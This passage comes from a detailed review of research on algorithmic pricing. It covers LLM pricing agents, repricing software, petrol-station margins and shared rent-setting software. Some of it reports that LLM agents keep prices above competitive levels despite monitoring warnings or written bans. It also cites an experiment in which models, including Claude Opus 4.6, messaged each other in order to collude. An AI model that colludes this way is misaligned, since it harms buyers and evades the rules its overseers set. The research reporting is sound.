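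Garra had less success with a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. With the profit prompt, the warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Replacing the profit prompt with the volume prompt, which mentions neither monitoring nor collusion, had lowered the price to 1.40. An authority that checked prompts only for a ban on collusion would miss whether they asked for profit or volume, which affected the price more than the warning did.

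Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Institutional AI* that a written ban produced no reliable improvement. They ran 90 simulations under each set of rules, using pairs of agents built on GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 mini is also the model that followed Keppo and colleagues' instruction, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies' findings conflict.

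The difference may come from the type of market. Agents that set prices can obey a ban on collusion in an obvious way, by charging less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' agents instead choose how much of two products to make, and collusion means dividing the products between them. If each firm concentrates on the product it makes more cheaply, this can look like ordinary specialisation, and an agent may not connect it with the ban. This explanation is untested, and the three instructions also differed in wording, which could account for the difference.

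Changing what the agents earn reduced collusion more reliably than a warning or a ban. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a public list of rules and penalties, and a separate program that looked for signs of coordination in the market results and applied the penalties. The program never altered the agents' choices directly. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 percent.

Garra's penalty was hidden. The agents saw only their profit after the deduction, which in each round was

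detection probability × accumulated overcharge.

The detection probability rose with the market price, and the overcharge built up whenever a seller charged more than the competitive price. With the profit prompt, the average price fell to 1.51, only slightly above the competitive level, and the agents' plans did not clearly show that they had recognised the penalty. However, the regulator had to know the competitive price to calculate the penalty, and that price is hard to work out in a real market.

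Garra also added a third seller that picked random prices centred on 1.47 and did not try to undercut anyone. This lowered the competitive price for the two language models to about 1.38, and they priced below that, at 1.33 with the profit prompt and 1.29 with the volume prompt. With only seven runs per prompt and one model, it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the extra competition and how much from disrupting the agents' usual pattern of following each other.

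### Beyond short simulations

If sellers change prices daily, 300 rounds last ten months; if they do so hourly, less than two weeks. Lee found in a pilot that results after 300 rounds were almost the same as after 200. That suggests outcomes among language models are stable, but a capable rival may change them. In one run, Bichler and colleagues matched an agent that chose a price every round against coin betting, a learner that uses the rival's price to calculate what each of its own prices would have earned. Coin betting stayed just below the agent's high price and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to around 0.19.

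The simulations also leave out much of what sellers deal with, such as changing costs, stock and new competitors. High prices are probably easier to maintain when little else changes, although Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when demand is random and when products differ. But the experiments may also understate the problem, because they prevent the agents from talking. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, in which models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could communicate other than through prices and did so to collude. This is closer to an ordinary cartel than to tacit collusion, and it would leave messages that investigators could find.

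Some firms already use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop. None of these examples shows what happens when several such agents compete. Some commercial designs also keep a person in charge. In one described by Bichler and colleagues, the agent prepares price changes for an employee to approve. Keppo and colleagues say that real deployments are too recent to have produced large-scale public data, so no one has yet directly measured whether language models have raised the prices buyers pay.

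## Faster repricing and automatic price matching

Pricing software can raise prices even if it isn't designed to learn or to seek high prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software quickly undercuts a rival's price by $3, whatever that price is. If the rival cuts its price, the software restores the $3 gap. The rival therefore can't win customers with a price cut, which gives it more reason to charge a high price.

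Repricing more often than a rival has a similar effect. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that when only one seller can respond to the other's price, both usually charge more.

### A slow seller and a fast one

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − (own price) + (rival's price) units a week. If the rival charges p, a seller earns the most by charging (1 + p)/2. When both set their prices every Monday for the whole week, each price is the best response to the other only if both sellers charge 1, the competitive price. Each then earns 1 a week.

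Now suppose seller 2 can change its price at any moment. It will charge (1 + p₁)/2 whatever seller 1's price p₁ is, and seller 1 can work this out in advance. If seller 1 cuts its price by 0.10, seller 2 will cut by 0.05, so seller 1 gains only 0.05 units of sales instead of 0.10. With seller 2's reply included, seller 1's profit is

p₁ · (1.5 − 0.5p₁),

which is highest at a price of 1.5. Seller 2 then charges 1.25. Seller 1 earns 1.125 and seller 2 earns 1.5625, so both do better than when they set prices together. Total sales are still 2 units, and buyers pay 34 percent more on average.

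The sellers' joint profit would be highest if both charged 1.5, and each would then earn 1.5. Their average profit gain Δ is therefore 0.69. This is close to what Q-learners achieved, even though seller 2 always charges its most profitable price and neither seller punishes the other.

At intermediate speeds, the result depends on α, the share of the week's sales that come after seller 2's first reply:

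p₁ = 3 / (3 − α)  and  p₂ = (6 − α) / (6 − 2α).

If sales are spread evenly over the week, these formulas give the following prices and profits.

| Seller 2 reprices | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, like seller 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice a week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Daily | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.44 |
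| Instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

Daily repricing is enough to produce 80 percent of the price increase. Seller 1 also has little reason to buy equally fast software, because both prices would then return to 1 and its profit would fall. Brown and MacKay therefore expect competing firms to choose different speeds.

### When both sellers use a formula

Equal speed keeps prices competitive only if both sellers choose freely at each update. Prices can be high again if each seller commits to a formula that its software applies for a while. Suppose both programs charge 1 + (rival's price)/3. Both formulas hold only when each price is 1.5, the joint-profit level. A seller facing this formula sells 2 − ⅔p units at a price of p. Its most profitable price is 1.5, so neither seller gains by changing its own formula.

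When one seller cuts its price by 0.10, the other's program cuts by only 0.033, less than the 0.05 in the previous example. Brown and MacKay point out that distinguishing such a formula from an ordinary competitive response would require detailed knowledge of demand. But they also prove that suitable formulas can sustain almost any pair of prices, including low ones. They expect high prices because low ones would require software that raises its price when a rival cuts, which seems an unlikely way to program it.

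Automatic price matching is a simpler formula. If seller 2 always matches seller 1's price, seller 1 sells one unit at any price up to 1.5, so it charges 1.5. Seller 2 could then earn 1.56 instead of 1.5 by charging 1.25, which is why matching is not an equilibrium in Brown and MacKay's model. But a firm might well give up that 4 percent gain to keep a simple rule. In laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson, which Brown and MacKay cite, people who used automated price matching earned more than people who set prices by hand.

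### Allergy drugs at five retailers

To see whether real sellers differ in repricing speed, Brown and MacKay collected 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs between April 2018 and October 2019. They took the prices from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, but they label the retailers A to E without identifying which is which.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Price of the same product, compared with A |
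|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | |
| B | Any hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the 72 hours after D changed a product's price, A changed its price for that product 13 percent more often than usual, and B 34 percent more often.

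Brown and MacKay then fitted a model of demand to the five retailers' prices and market shares and calculated what the retailers would charge if they all set prices simultaneously. Compared with that benchmark, differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2 percent and profits by 9.6 percent, and lowered consumer surplus by 4.1 percent. Retailer A's profit rose by 22 percent, while D's and E's rose by about 4 percent each. A merger between C and one of the other four also raised the merged firm's prices more, by an average of 10.9 percent compared with 5.6 percent under simultaneous pricing.

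These are estimates from a model, since nobody observed the same retailers without their software. Brown and MacKay had to infer market shares mainly from Google searches and assumed that all five retailers had the same costs. They also assumed that fast retailers reply before slower ones have sold much, although the replies in their data took two to three days. In the two-seller example, a reply after two and a half days would produce prices of 1.27 and 1.14, a little over half of the full increase. The 5.2 percent estimate may therefore be too high.

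In Brown and MacKay's model, differences in repricing speed explain only part of the price gaps in the table. D and E would charge 32 and 36 percent more than A even if all five set prices simultaneously, because D and E face less competition for their customers. Speed explains more of the gap between A and B, which would shrink from 8 to 2 percent with simultaneous pricing.

### Undercutting and resets on Amazon

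Many independent sellers on Amazon offer the same product, so a small price cut can win most of the sales. They can subscribe to a repricer, a program that tracks rivals' prices and changes the seller's own. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff examined the repricers on a 2022 list of recommended tools. All could undercut the cheapest rival down to the seller's chosen minimum. Most could also reset the price to a chosen maximum when a price war reached that minimum. Some reset on a timer, and one product raises the price in the hours with the fewest sales, "in order to help drive prices up". The Sling reports that repricers are openly advertised as a way to avoid price wars.

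Repricing software lowers prices at first. Musolff found that sellers who started using a repricer cut their prices by 16.9 percent and that market prices fell by 9.7 percent. On the first day, the seller's price was about 7 percent lower, but the price in the Buy Box (the offer behind Amazon's main purchase button) had hardly changed. After 60 days, the Buy Box price was about 9 percent lower.

Two sellers that always undercut each other end up pricing at cost, but one of them can prevent this by periodically raising its price. Suppose two sellers with no costs take turns setting whole-dollar prices, and the cheaper one sells 20 − p units at price p, so the monopoly price is $10. The first seller always charges $1 less than its rival. The second does the same until its next price would be $4, and then jumps to $16. The first follows with $15, the second charges $14, and so on down to $5,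 when the second jumps again. Over this 12-round cycle, the price buyers pay averages $9.58, and the two sellers together earn 89 percent of the monopoly profit.

The reset works because an undercutting rule follows its rival's price up as well as down. The resetting seller loses the sales while its price is high, so it earns 38 a round while its rival earns 50. But both would earn nothing if a price war drove their prices down to cost.

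A rival could break the cycle by holding its price at 5. The resetting program would then stay at 16, and the rival would make every sale and earn 75 a round. An undercutting rule cannot hold a fixed price, but a resetting rule can if its owner sets the minimum and maximum to the same price. Musolff proves that two sellers with resetting software both end up pricing at cost, provided they undercut in small enough steps. A second undercutting seller would also stop the cycle, because the two would keep undercutting each other instead of responding to the reset.

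Musolff found that resets raised prices in the Amazon data where competition was limited. After a seller in a market with fewer than six serious competitors adopted a resetting strategy, rivals' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Rivals' highest daily prices had barely changed after 30 days and were about 8 percent higher after 90. Undercutting software would follow a reset almost at once, so some of this slow increase may come from people changing their settings, or from whatever led the seller to adopt resets. In more crowded markets, the effects on rivals' prices and market prices were weaker and less clear.

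Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common if the available software stays the same. But cycles were still rare in the data, even among products chosen because at least one seller used a repricer.

### A learning program against a fixed rule

When one of two sellers replaces a rule like these with a learning program, the learner is in much the same position as Brown and MacKay's slow seller. It can learn how the rule responds to each price, then choose the price that earns the most after the rule responds. Xu proves in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* that neither seller's price falls as a result of the switch, and that both may rise. The proof assumes the learner is patient and fully learns its rival's rule. It also assumes the rule never sets a price above the learner's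 price in the previous round and never responds to a higher price with a lower one.

Xu tested this by running each rule against a Q-learning algorithm 1,000 times in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Every run ended at the predicted prices.

| Rival's rule | Learner's final price | Rival's final price | Learner's Δ | Rival's Δ |
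|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable reply to the learner's last price | 1.70 | 1.59 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Undercut by one price step | 1.92 | 1.89 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Monopoly price if the learner charged it, otherwise the competitive price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match the learner, up to 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Under the first two rules, both sellers charged the competitive price before the learner was adopted. Under the other two, prices could already have been as high as those in the table, so adoption did not necessarily raise them.

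In these results, the seller that keeps its rule never earns less than the learner, and sometimes earns much more. Each firm might therefore prefer its rival to buy the learning software. When the second firm also switched to the software, prices rose further if its old rule was the most profitable reply, but fell if its old rule was undercutting.

The price also depended on how much weight the learner gave to future profits. When Xu lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.5, the learner facing the undercutting rule settled at a price of 1.70 instead of 1.92, still well above the competitive price. Less exploration also left prices against the undercutting rule below the predicted level, unless the learner started with better estimates.

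### When fast undercutting lowers prices

Faster repricing raises prices only if the slower seller anticipates the faster seller's response. Suppose both sellers in the linear example have gradually raised their prices to 1.4, and seller 1 then keeps its price there for months. Fast software would cut seller 2's price to 1.2, and buyers would gain until seller 1 reconsidered its price. This may explain much of the fall in prices that Musolff measured, since many Amazon sellers did not use repricers. Xu's assumptions exclude this case, because a rival with a fixed high price would sometimes charge more than the learner.

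If the slow seller anticipates the fast seller's reply, the outcome depends on how similar the products are. When buyers have strong preferences, the slow seller keeps enough customers to make a high price worthwhile even after the fast seller undercuts it, so a difference in speed is enough to keep prices high. With identical products, the slow seller would lose nearly all its sales, and several fast undercutters would drive prices towards cost. High prices then depend on resets or price matching, and resets work best with few rivals.

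Musolff calculates that, in one market with linear demand, resets are worthwhile only if each undercut takes at least about 5 percent of the rival's sales. If it takes less, the resetting seller earns more by staying near the monopoly price and letting its rival sit just below. Amazon is far above this threshold, since a 1 percent price cut there can take more than half of a rival's sales. Sellers that match each other's prices could also settle near the monopoly price without cycles. Musolff notes that their steady prices would be hard to tell from competitive ones without reliable data on margins.

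## What happened where sellers adopted pricing software

Margins are easier to measure for petrol than for most goods on Amazon, because daily wholesale prices are available. But even for petrol, researchers seldom know which sellers use pricing software. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a key reason why nobody had linked its adoption to higher prices in a real market.

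Much of what researchers know about pricing software comes from the companies that sell it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites work by Calzolari and Hanspach on the repricing tools available to sellers on platforms such as Amazon. In their sample, 56 percent of providers claimed to use some form of AI, and the rest used simpler methods such as fixed rules. Only 27 percent of the tools were advertised as self-learning. Large retailers such as Zalando and Walmart combine machine learning with numerical optimisation, while Alibaba's researchers have described a pricing system that uses a form of Q-learning. A field study of "pricing software" therefore usually measures the combined effect of different methods in unknown proportions.

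Sellers that adopt software differ from those that don't. In Germany, the petrol stations that appear to have adopted it were in denser areas and faced more competitors. Their owners may have been better managers, or have bought the software because local conditions were changing. Any of these differences could affect margins even if the software did nothing.

### Inferring adoption from prices

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with data on German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations there have had to report every price change to a government database, which passes it on to websites and phone apps. Trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

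The January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues uses data on 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 to infer which ones adopted pricing software. It looks for sudden changes in three measures: how often a station changes its price, how large the changes are, and how quickly it responds to a rival. For each measure, a statistical test compares the station's behaviour before and after every possible week and picks the week with the sharpest break. A station counts as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fall within four weeks of each other.

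This rule picked out 3,323 stations, or 21 percent. More than half of their breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017, which fits the reported arrival of the software. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine. At stations with a break in response time, it fell from 64 minutes to 54. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise a later version that uses responses to crude oil prices and local weather instead of the size of price changes. That version identifies about 20 percent of stations as adopters.

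No customer list exists to check these labels against. A station could have been labelled an adopter because it was reacting to a neighbour's new software. That cannot have happened everywhere, because in 390 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only one station ever showed the breaks.

To separate the effect of the software from the kind of station that buys it, the researchers looked at the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted it. Headquarters often train staff or subsidise equipment, so a station is more likely to adopt when its brand is promoting the technology. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 points. The researchers then used the share as an instrument, estimating how margins changed with the part of adoption that it predicts.

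The results depend heavily on this step, because a simpler comparison found a negligible effect on margins. The instrument is valid only if a brand's decision to adopt affects a station's margin solely through the software. This would not hold if a brand introduced a high-price policy along with the software. But such a policy should also have raised margins where only one of two stations adopted, and margins there did not rise. When the researchers instead used local broadband quality to predict adoption, they found similar but somewhat larger effects.

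### Margins rose where both stations adopted

The average station in the data earned 8.3 cents a litre over the wholesale price, before its own running costs. The 2021 draft gives these changes after adoption:

| Local market (one postcode) | Change in margin, cents per litre | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no other station nearby | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Adopter with at least one other station | +0.9 | 0.2 |
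| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 1.2 |

Where both stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by 38 percent and the pump price rose by 4 euro cents a litre, or 3 percent. Where only one did, neither the average margin nor the margin of the station without software changed significantly.

Better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices should help a station whether or not its rival has the same software, so they would not easily explain a rise in margins that appears only when both stations adopt it. The comparison with stations that have no local rival is less convincing in this draft, because the estimate for those stations is so imprecise that their margins could also have risen by 0.9 cents.

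The 38 percent figure is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 10 to 66 percent, because both stations adopted in only about 100 of the two-station markets. The estimate also differs between versions. In a 2020 version that used a different grade of petrol, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28 percent. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40 percent for markets with two or three stations. The figure is 30 percent in the announcement of a 2024 talk by Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024). The average effect on all adopters was 9 percent in the 2021 draft and about 15 percent in Clark and Ershov's summary. In every version, the increase is large where all the local stations adopted.

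### Was the software learning?

Margins in two-station markets rose slowly after both stations adopted pricing software. In the 2021 draft, they were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, with a standard error of 1.8 cents. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned to collude, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did in simulation.

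The time scales don't match well, however. Even if a station's software reconsidered its price every five minutes around the clock, it would make only about 105,000 choices in a year. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average. If the German software did learn to collude, it must have learned faster or trained in advance. Owners and vendors could also have caused the delay by adjusting the settings as they gained experience. One vendor says that 80 to 90 percent of station owners leave its default settings alone, which makes adjustment by owners less likely but doesn't rule out adjustment by vendors.

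The stations also began responding to price cuts in a way that resembles punishment. After both had adopted the software, the probability that a station responded to its rival's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no such rise for price increases. In markets without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about 10 percent of days. This almost stopped when both adopted.

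Such quick responses would make undercutting pointless, but automatic price matching would have the same effect without any learning. Some of the measured increase in speed may be a product of the method, because the study used response time to help identify adopters. The method would not explain why stations responded faster to price cuts but not to price increases.

Assad and colleagues consider two other explanations. They reject the first, learning errors, because they would expect margins to start high and then fall as the software improved. This argument does not rule them out, because Baek and colleagues' simulated sellers made errors that pushed prices up over time. The second is Brown and MacKay's theory of unequal speed, which predicts higher prices when only one seller adopts faster software. The German data show no such increase, although a fall in response time from 64 minutes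 to 54 may be too small to test the theory.

A shared vendor is harder to rule out. If both stations in a market bought the same program, it could have set their prices to raise their joint profit, and margins would again have risen only where both adopted. The researchers could not see which vendor supplied each station. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that the Danish vendor a2i had been serving German stations since that summer, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census of petrol-pricing software to find out whether the increase came from stations that used the same program or different ones.

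### What people do without software

Petrol retailers can also learn to avoid competition without pricing software, as Byrne and de Roos documented in Australia in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019). Assad and colleagues note that the move to high prices there was slow too, and that earlier studies of coordination between petrol stations found margin increases similar in size to those they found. A slow rise in margins is therefore not enough to identify machine learning.

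It also means that the competitive price is not always the right benchmark for judging pricing software. If the people who set prices before were already colluding to some extent, replacing them with software would do less harm than a comparison with the competitive price suggests. Werner measured the difference by putting people and Q-learners in the same market.

In this market, two or three sellers with no costs choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if it charges no more than 4. The monopoly price is therefore 4, and Werner uses 1 as the competitive price. Werner trained the programs in a thousand simulated markets for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, then chose one that earned high profits, was hard to exploit and could return to high prices after a disruption.

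The 313 participants, from the University of Düsseldorf's subject pool, took part online in 2021. Each session had three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents in each game. Participants knew which sellers were programs but not how the programs, which were no longer learning during the games, chose their prices. Some participants made no decisions and received a program's profits, so that undercutting a program cost a real person money.

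| Average market price | No programs | One program | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

Two human sellers already charged about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing one of them with a program made no significant difference, but replacing both raised the price almost to the monopoly level. Assad and colleagues found the same pattern in German towns with two gas stations.

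Experience mattered more with three sellers than with two. Groups of three people charged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, by which time their prices were not significantly different from those of three programs. Pairs of people also raised their prices, from 2.14 to 2.84, but still charged less than pairs of programs.

The chosen program uses Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, a strategy with a one-round punishment that many of den Boer and colleagues' Q-learners had found. Here it switches between prices of 4 and 1. Because of the payoffs, this strategy works better with two sellers than with three. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. If one undercuts the other by charging 3, it earns 180 in that round and 30 in the punishment round. With a discount factor of 0.95, those two rounds are worth 208.5, compared with 234 for staying at 4.

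When three sellers hold a price of 4, each earns only 80 per round. A seller that undercuts the others still earns 180, then 20 in the next round while being punished. Undercutting is worth 199 over the two rounds, compared with 156 for holding the price, so a single round of punishment no longer deters it. Among the 100 best programs for three sellers, 53 had learned longer punishments.

A single program among three sellers seems to have lowered prices, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). The program returns to a price of 4 only after a round in which all three sellers charged 4 or all three charged 1, which may rarely happen when the other two sellers are people who don't know this rule. Werner also describes an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which a program playing tit-for-tat, which responds in kind, made markets with two human sellers more collusive. The effect of one program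 evidently depends on its strategy.

These results make the programs look somewhat better than they typically are, because Werner used the learning settings of the best performer. Across all settings, 53 percent of the strategies learned in three-seller markets were simply to charge the competitive price. With the settings chosen for the two-seller market, a program still picks its price at random 37 percent of the time after 100 million rounds, so a firm could train it only in simulation.

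Werner also decided who would use a program, whereas real firms decide for themselves. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave participants that choice and tested whether they would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could override its recommendations. Adoption fell in both versions as participants gained experience. The study found only limited evidence that algorithms increased collusion when people were free to choose them.

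### How large the effect is and what causes it

The effect on German drivers as a whole was probably small by the end of 2018. In the 2021 draft, adopters made up 21 percent of stations and raised their prices by an average of 0.6 cents a litre. If other stations' prices didn't change, the average across all stations rose by about 0.12 cents, less than a tenth of a percent. The 4-cent increase applied only where both stations in a two-station market adopted. Prices could rise much further if adoption spread, but the data do not show what would happen in cities where many stations compete.

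Some buyers may even have gained. The highest prices fell by 1.2 cents a litre at stations that adopted the software and had no local rival, perhaps because it avoided charging more than was profitable. Musolff likewise found that repricing software on Amazon lowered prices at first.

Lee calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial". That seems fair for markets with few sellers, but the evidence does not point to a single cause. Brown and MacKay attribute higher drug prices to differences in pricing speed, and Musolff attributes increases on Amazon to programs that reset prices after a price war. Neither explanation requires software that learns to collude. The German study comes closest to showing that software does learn to collude, since margins rose slowly and only where all the local stations had adopted it. But nobody has examined the programs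 that set those prices, and two stations using one vendor's software could have produced the same pattern.

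## Competitors that use the same pricing software

Researchers could not see which vendor supplied each German petrol station, but they can often identify the vendor in American rental housing. Many owners of large apartment buildings let a management company set rents, and many of those companies buy rent recommendations from RealPage, a Texas software firm. Its products include YieldStar, AI Revenue Management (YieldStar's successor), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage acquired from a competitor in December 2017.

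### What a shared vendor can do

A landlord knows its own leases and vacancies and can look up its rivals' advertised rents. A vendor that serves many landlords can also see the rents in their signed leases. With more data it can estimate demand better, so its clients' rents may change even if each client still competes. For example, a landlord that learns early that demand is falling will cut its rent sooner.

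Whether shared pricing software coordinates rents depends on whose profit it maximises. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that a typical building loses about 3 percent of its tenants if it alone raises rents by 1 percent. If all the large buildings in their data raised rents by 1 percent together, they would lose only 1.3 percent. Software recommends a competitive rent if it uses the first estimate and something close to a monopoly rent if it uses the second. A landlord could not easily tell from the recommendation which estimate the software used. RealPage has said that it uses pooled rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price, but Calder-Wang and Kim could not establish whether this meant demand for one client's apartments or for all its clients' apartments.

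A landlord who receives a price recommendation meant to maximize landlords' joint profit would usually earn more by charging a little less, so the vendor also has to discourage overrides. On the YieldStar screen that Calder-Wang and Kim describe, the manager can choose "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of recommendations. That rate alone does little to prove that the software coordinates prices, since managers would also accept good competitive advice.

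Competitors that use different vendors may have some of the same problems. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that programs trained on similar data, or built on the same pre-trained model, can make correlated predictions without any agreement between the firms.

### A vendor that sells to both sides

*The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) shows that consumers can lose even when the vendor has no agreement with its clients and only wants to earn as much as possible from selling software.

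This example uses Harrington's numbers, but with only two levels of demand. Two sellers each have a unit cost of 10 and sell a − (own price) + 0.6 × (rival's price) units. Demand is weak (a = 80) half the time and strong (a = 120) the other half. The vendor's software detects the level of demand. A seller without the software doesn't know the level, so it must charge the same price in both cases. The vendor sets a flat fee and a pricing rule, and a seller that pays the fee must follow the rule.

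No seller would pay for software that charges the monopoly prices, 105 when demand is weak and 155 when it is strong, because a seller would earn more if only its rival used it. Two sellers that both used the software would earn 6,010 each on average. A seller that turned it down could charge 94 while its rival charged an average of 130, and would earn 7,056.

A seller will pay up to the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it, given that its rival has it. A seller without the software can't adjust its price to demand, so its profit depends only on its rival's average price. The vendor therefore keeps that average at the competitive level, since a higher one would make it more profitable to go without the software. But the vendor can make prices vary more with demand, which raises its clients' profits without helping a seller that stays out. The vendor's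 best pricing rule has the same average as the competitive price and varies with demand as much as the monopoly price does.

| | One price, no software | Each seller's own software | Vendor's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price when demand is weak | 78.57 | 64.29 | 53.57 |
| Price when demand is strong | 78.57 | 92.86 | 103.57 |
| Average profit of each seller, before any fee | 4,702 | 4,906 | 4,952 |
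| Average consumer surplus | 12,755 | 12,265 | 12,005 |

The middle column is the fair comparison because it shows what sellers would do if each could track demand with its own software. Each would limit its price increases when demand is strong, for fear of losing customers to the other. The vendor's rule raises prices more, since both rise together. Average sales are the same in every column, but with the vendor's software, buyers get fewer units when they value them most. Compared with the middle column, buyers lose 260 and the two sellers together gain 92.

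The sellers may not keep that gain. If adoption has no other costs, the vendor can charge each seller a fee of 250, which leaves it with the 4,702 it earned before anyone could track demand. Harrington also finds that the vendor's design does more harm when the sellers' products are more alike, because competition would otherwise have kept their prices closer to cost.

The average price stays competitive only if the vendor cannot take a share of its clients' profits and its pricing rule cannot depend on whether the rival is also a client. Harrington imposes both restrictions because a vendor without them could act as a cartel manager, charging monopoly prices when both sellers had signed up and competitive prices otherwise. Real vendors know who their clients are, so the second restriction has to come from law rather than technology. The result also requires demand to vary enough. If it hardly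 varies, the vendor sells its software to only one of the two sellers and commits that seller to a higher average price, which the rival partly matches.

Real clients can usually override a recommendation. In the example, a seller whose rival charges 103.57 would do better to charge about 96. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let sellers override recommendations and find that the vendor can deter them by threatening to refuse future service. The average price again stays competitive, and prices swing more as more firms adopt the software. According to a disclosure in the paper, a defendant in private litigation over a data analytics company had retained Harrington. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest a reason why a vendor might still raise the average price. If coordinated prices rise as more landlords join, existing clients see the software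 becoming more valuable and are more likely to renew.

### Rents and vacancies in 50 cities

Calder-Wang and Kim collected annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas. By the final year, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies had bought which program, and when. By 2019, about 25 percent of the buildings and 34 percent of the apartments used pricing software, and all 20 of the largest management companies had adopted it. The researchers divided each metropolitan area into four segments by rent level. Of the 200 segments, 197 had at least one building that used the software, and in 29 segments most buildings used it.

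A recession helps to separate the effects of better information from those of coordination. Better information should lead users of the software to cut rents faster than other landlords and fill more apartments, whereas coordination should keep their rents and vacancies up. In 2009, users charged nearly 4 percent less than comparable non-users, which is good evidence that the software responds to demand. Their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points higher, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out chance. By 2015 they were charging 2.7 percent more than non-users, with occupancy 0.7 percentage points lower, but both better information and coordination should have this effect in a boom.

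The researchers therefore compared neighbourhoods. If the software only improves information, wider use should move its users' rents and occupancy in the same direction. Instead, when YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's apartments rose by 10 percentage points, rents in YieldStar buildings were 0.4 percent higher and occupancy was 0.4 points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7 percent and 0.6 points. One program's share had no clear effect on buildings that used the other. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could also produce this pattern.

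Their main test tries to account for costs. Using data from ten cities, they estimated how renters choose between buildings. They then calculated the markup each building would charge if it maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs. If a theory of pricing is right, the costs it implies should be unrelated to things that affect only markups, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

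For 2009 to 2017, a model of joint profit maximization fit the data better for each program's users. The test statistics differ slightly between the paper's text and its table, but all are between 2.2 and 2.9, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. After RealPage bought LRO, the test of full coordination among all its clients was inconclusive, which is consistent with RealPage's statement that it ran the two programs separately.

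The test shows that rents look coordinated, but not why. The software might be designed to maximise joint profit, or it might just underestimate how readily tenants leave. When prices move together, sellers who ignore their rivals' prices make this mistake, and a shared program could make neighbours' rents move together. The difference between these explanations would matter a great deal to a court.

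### How much more tenants pay

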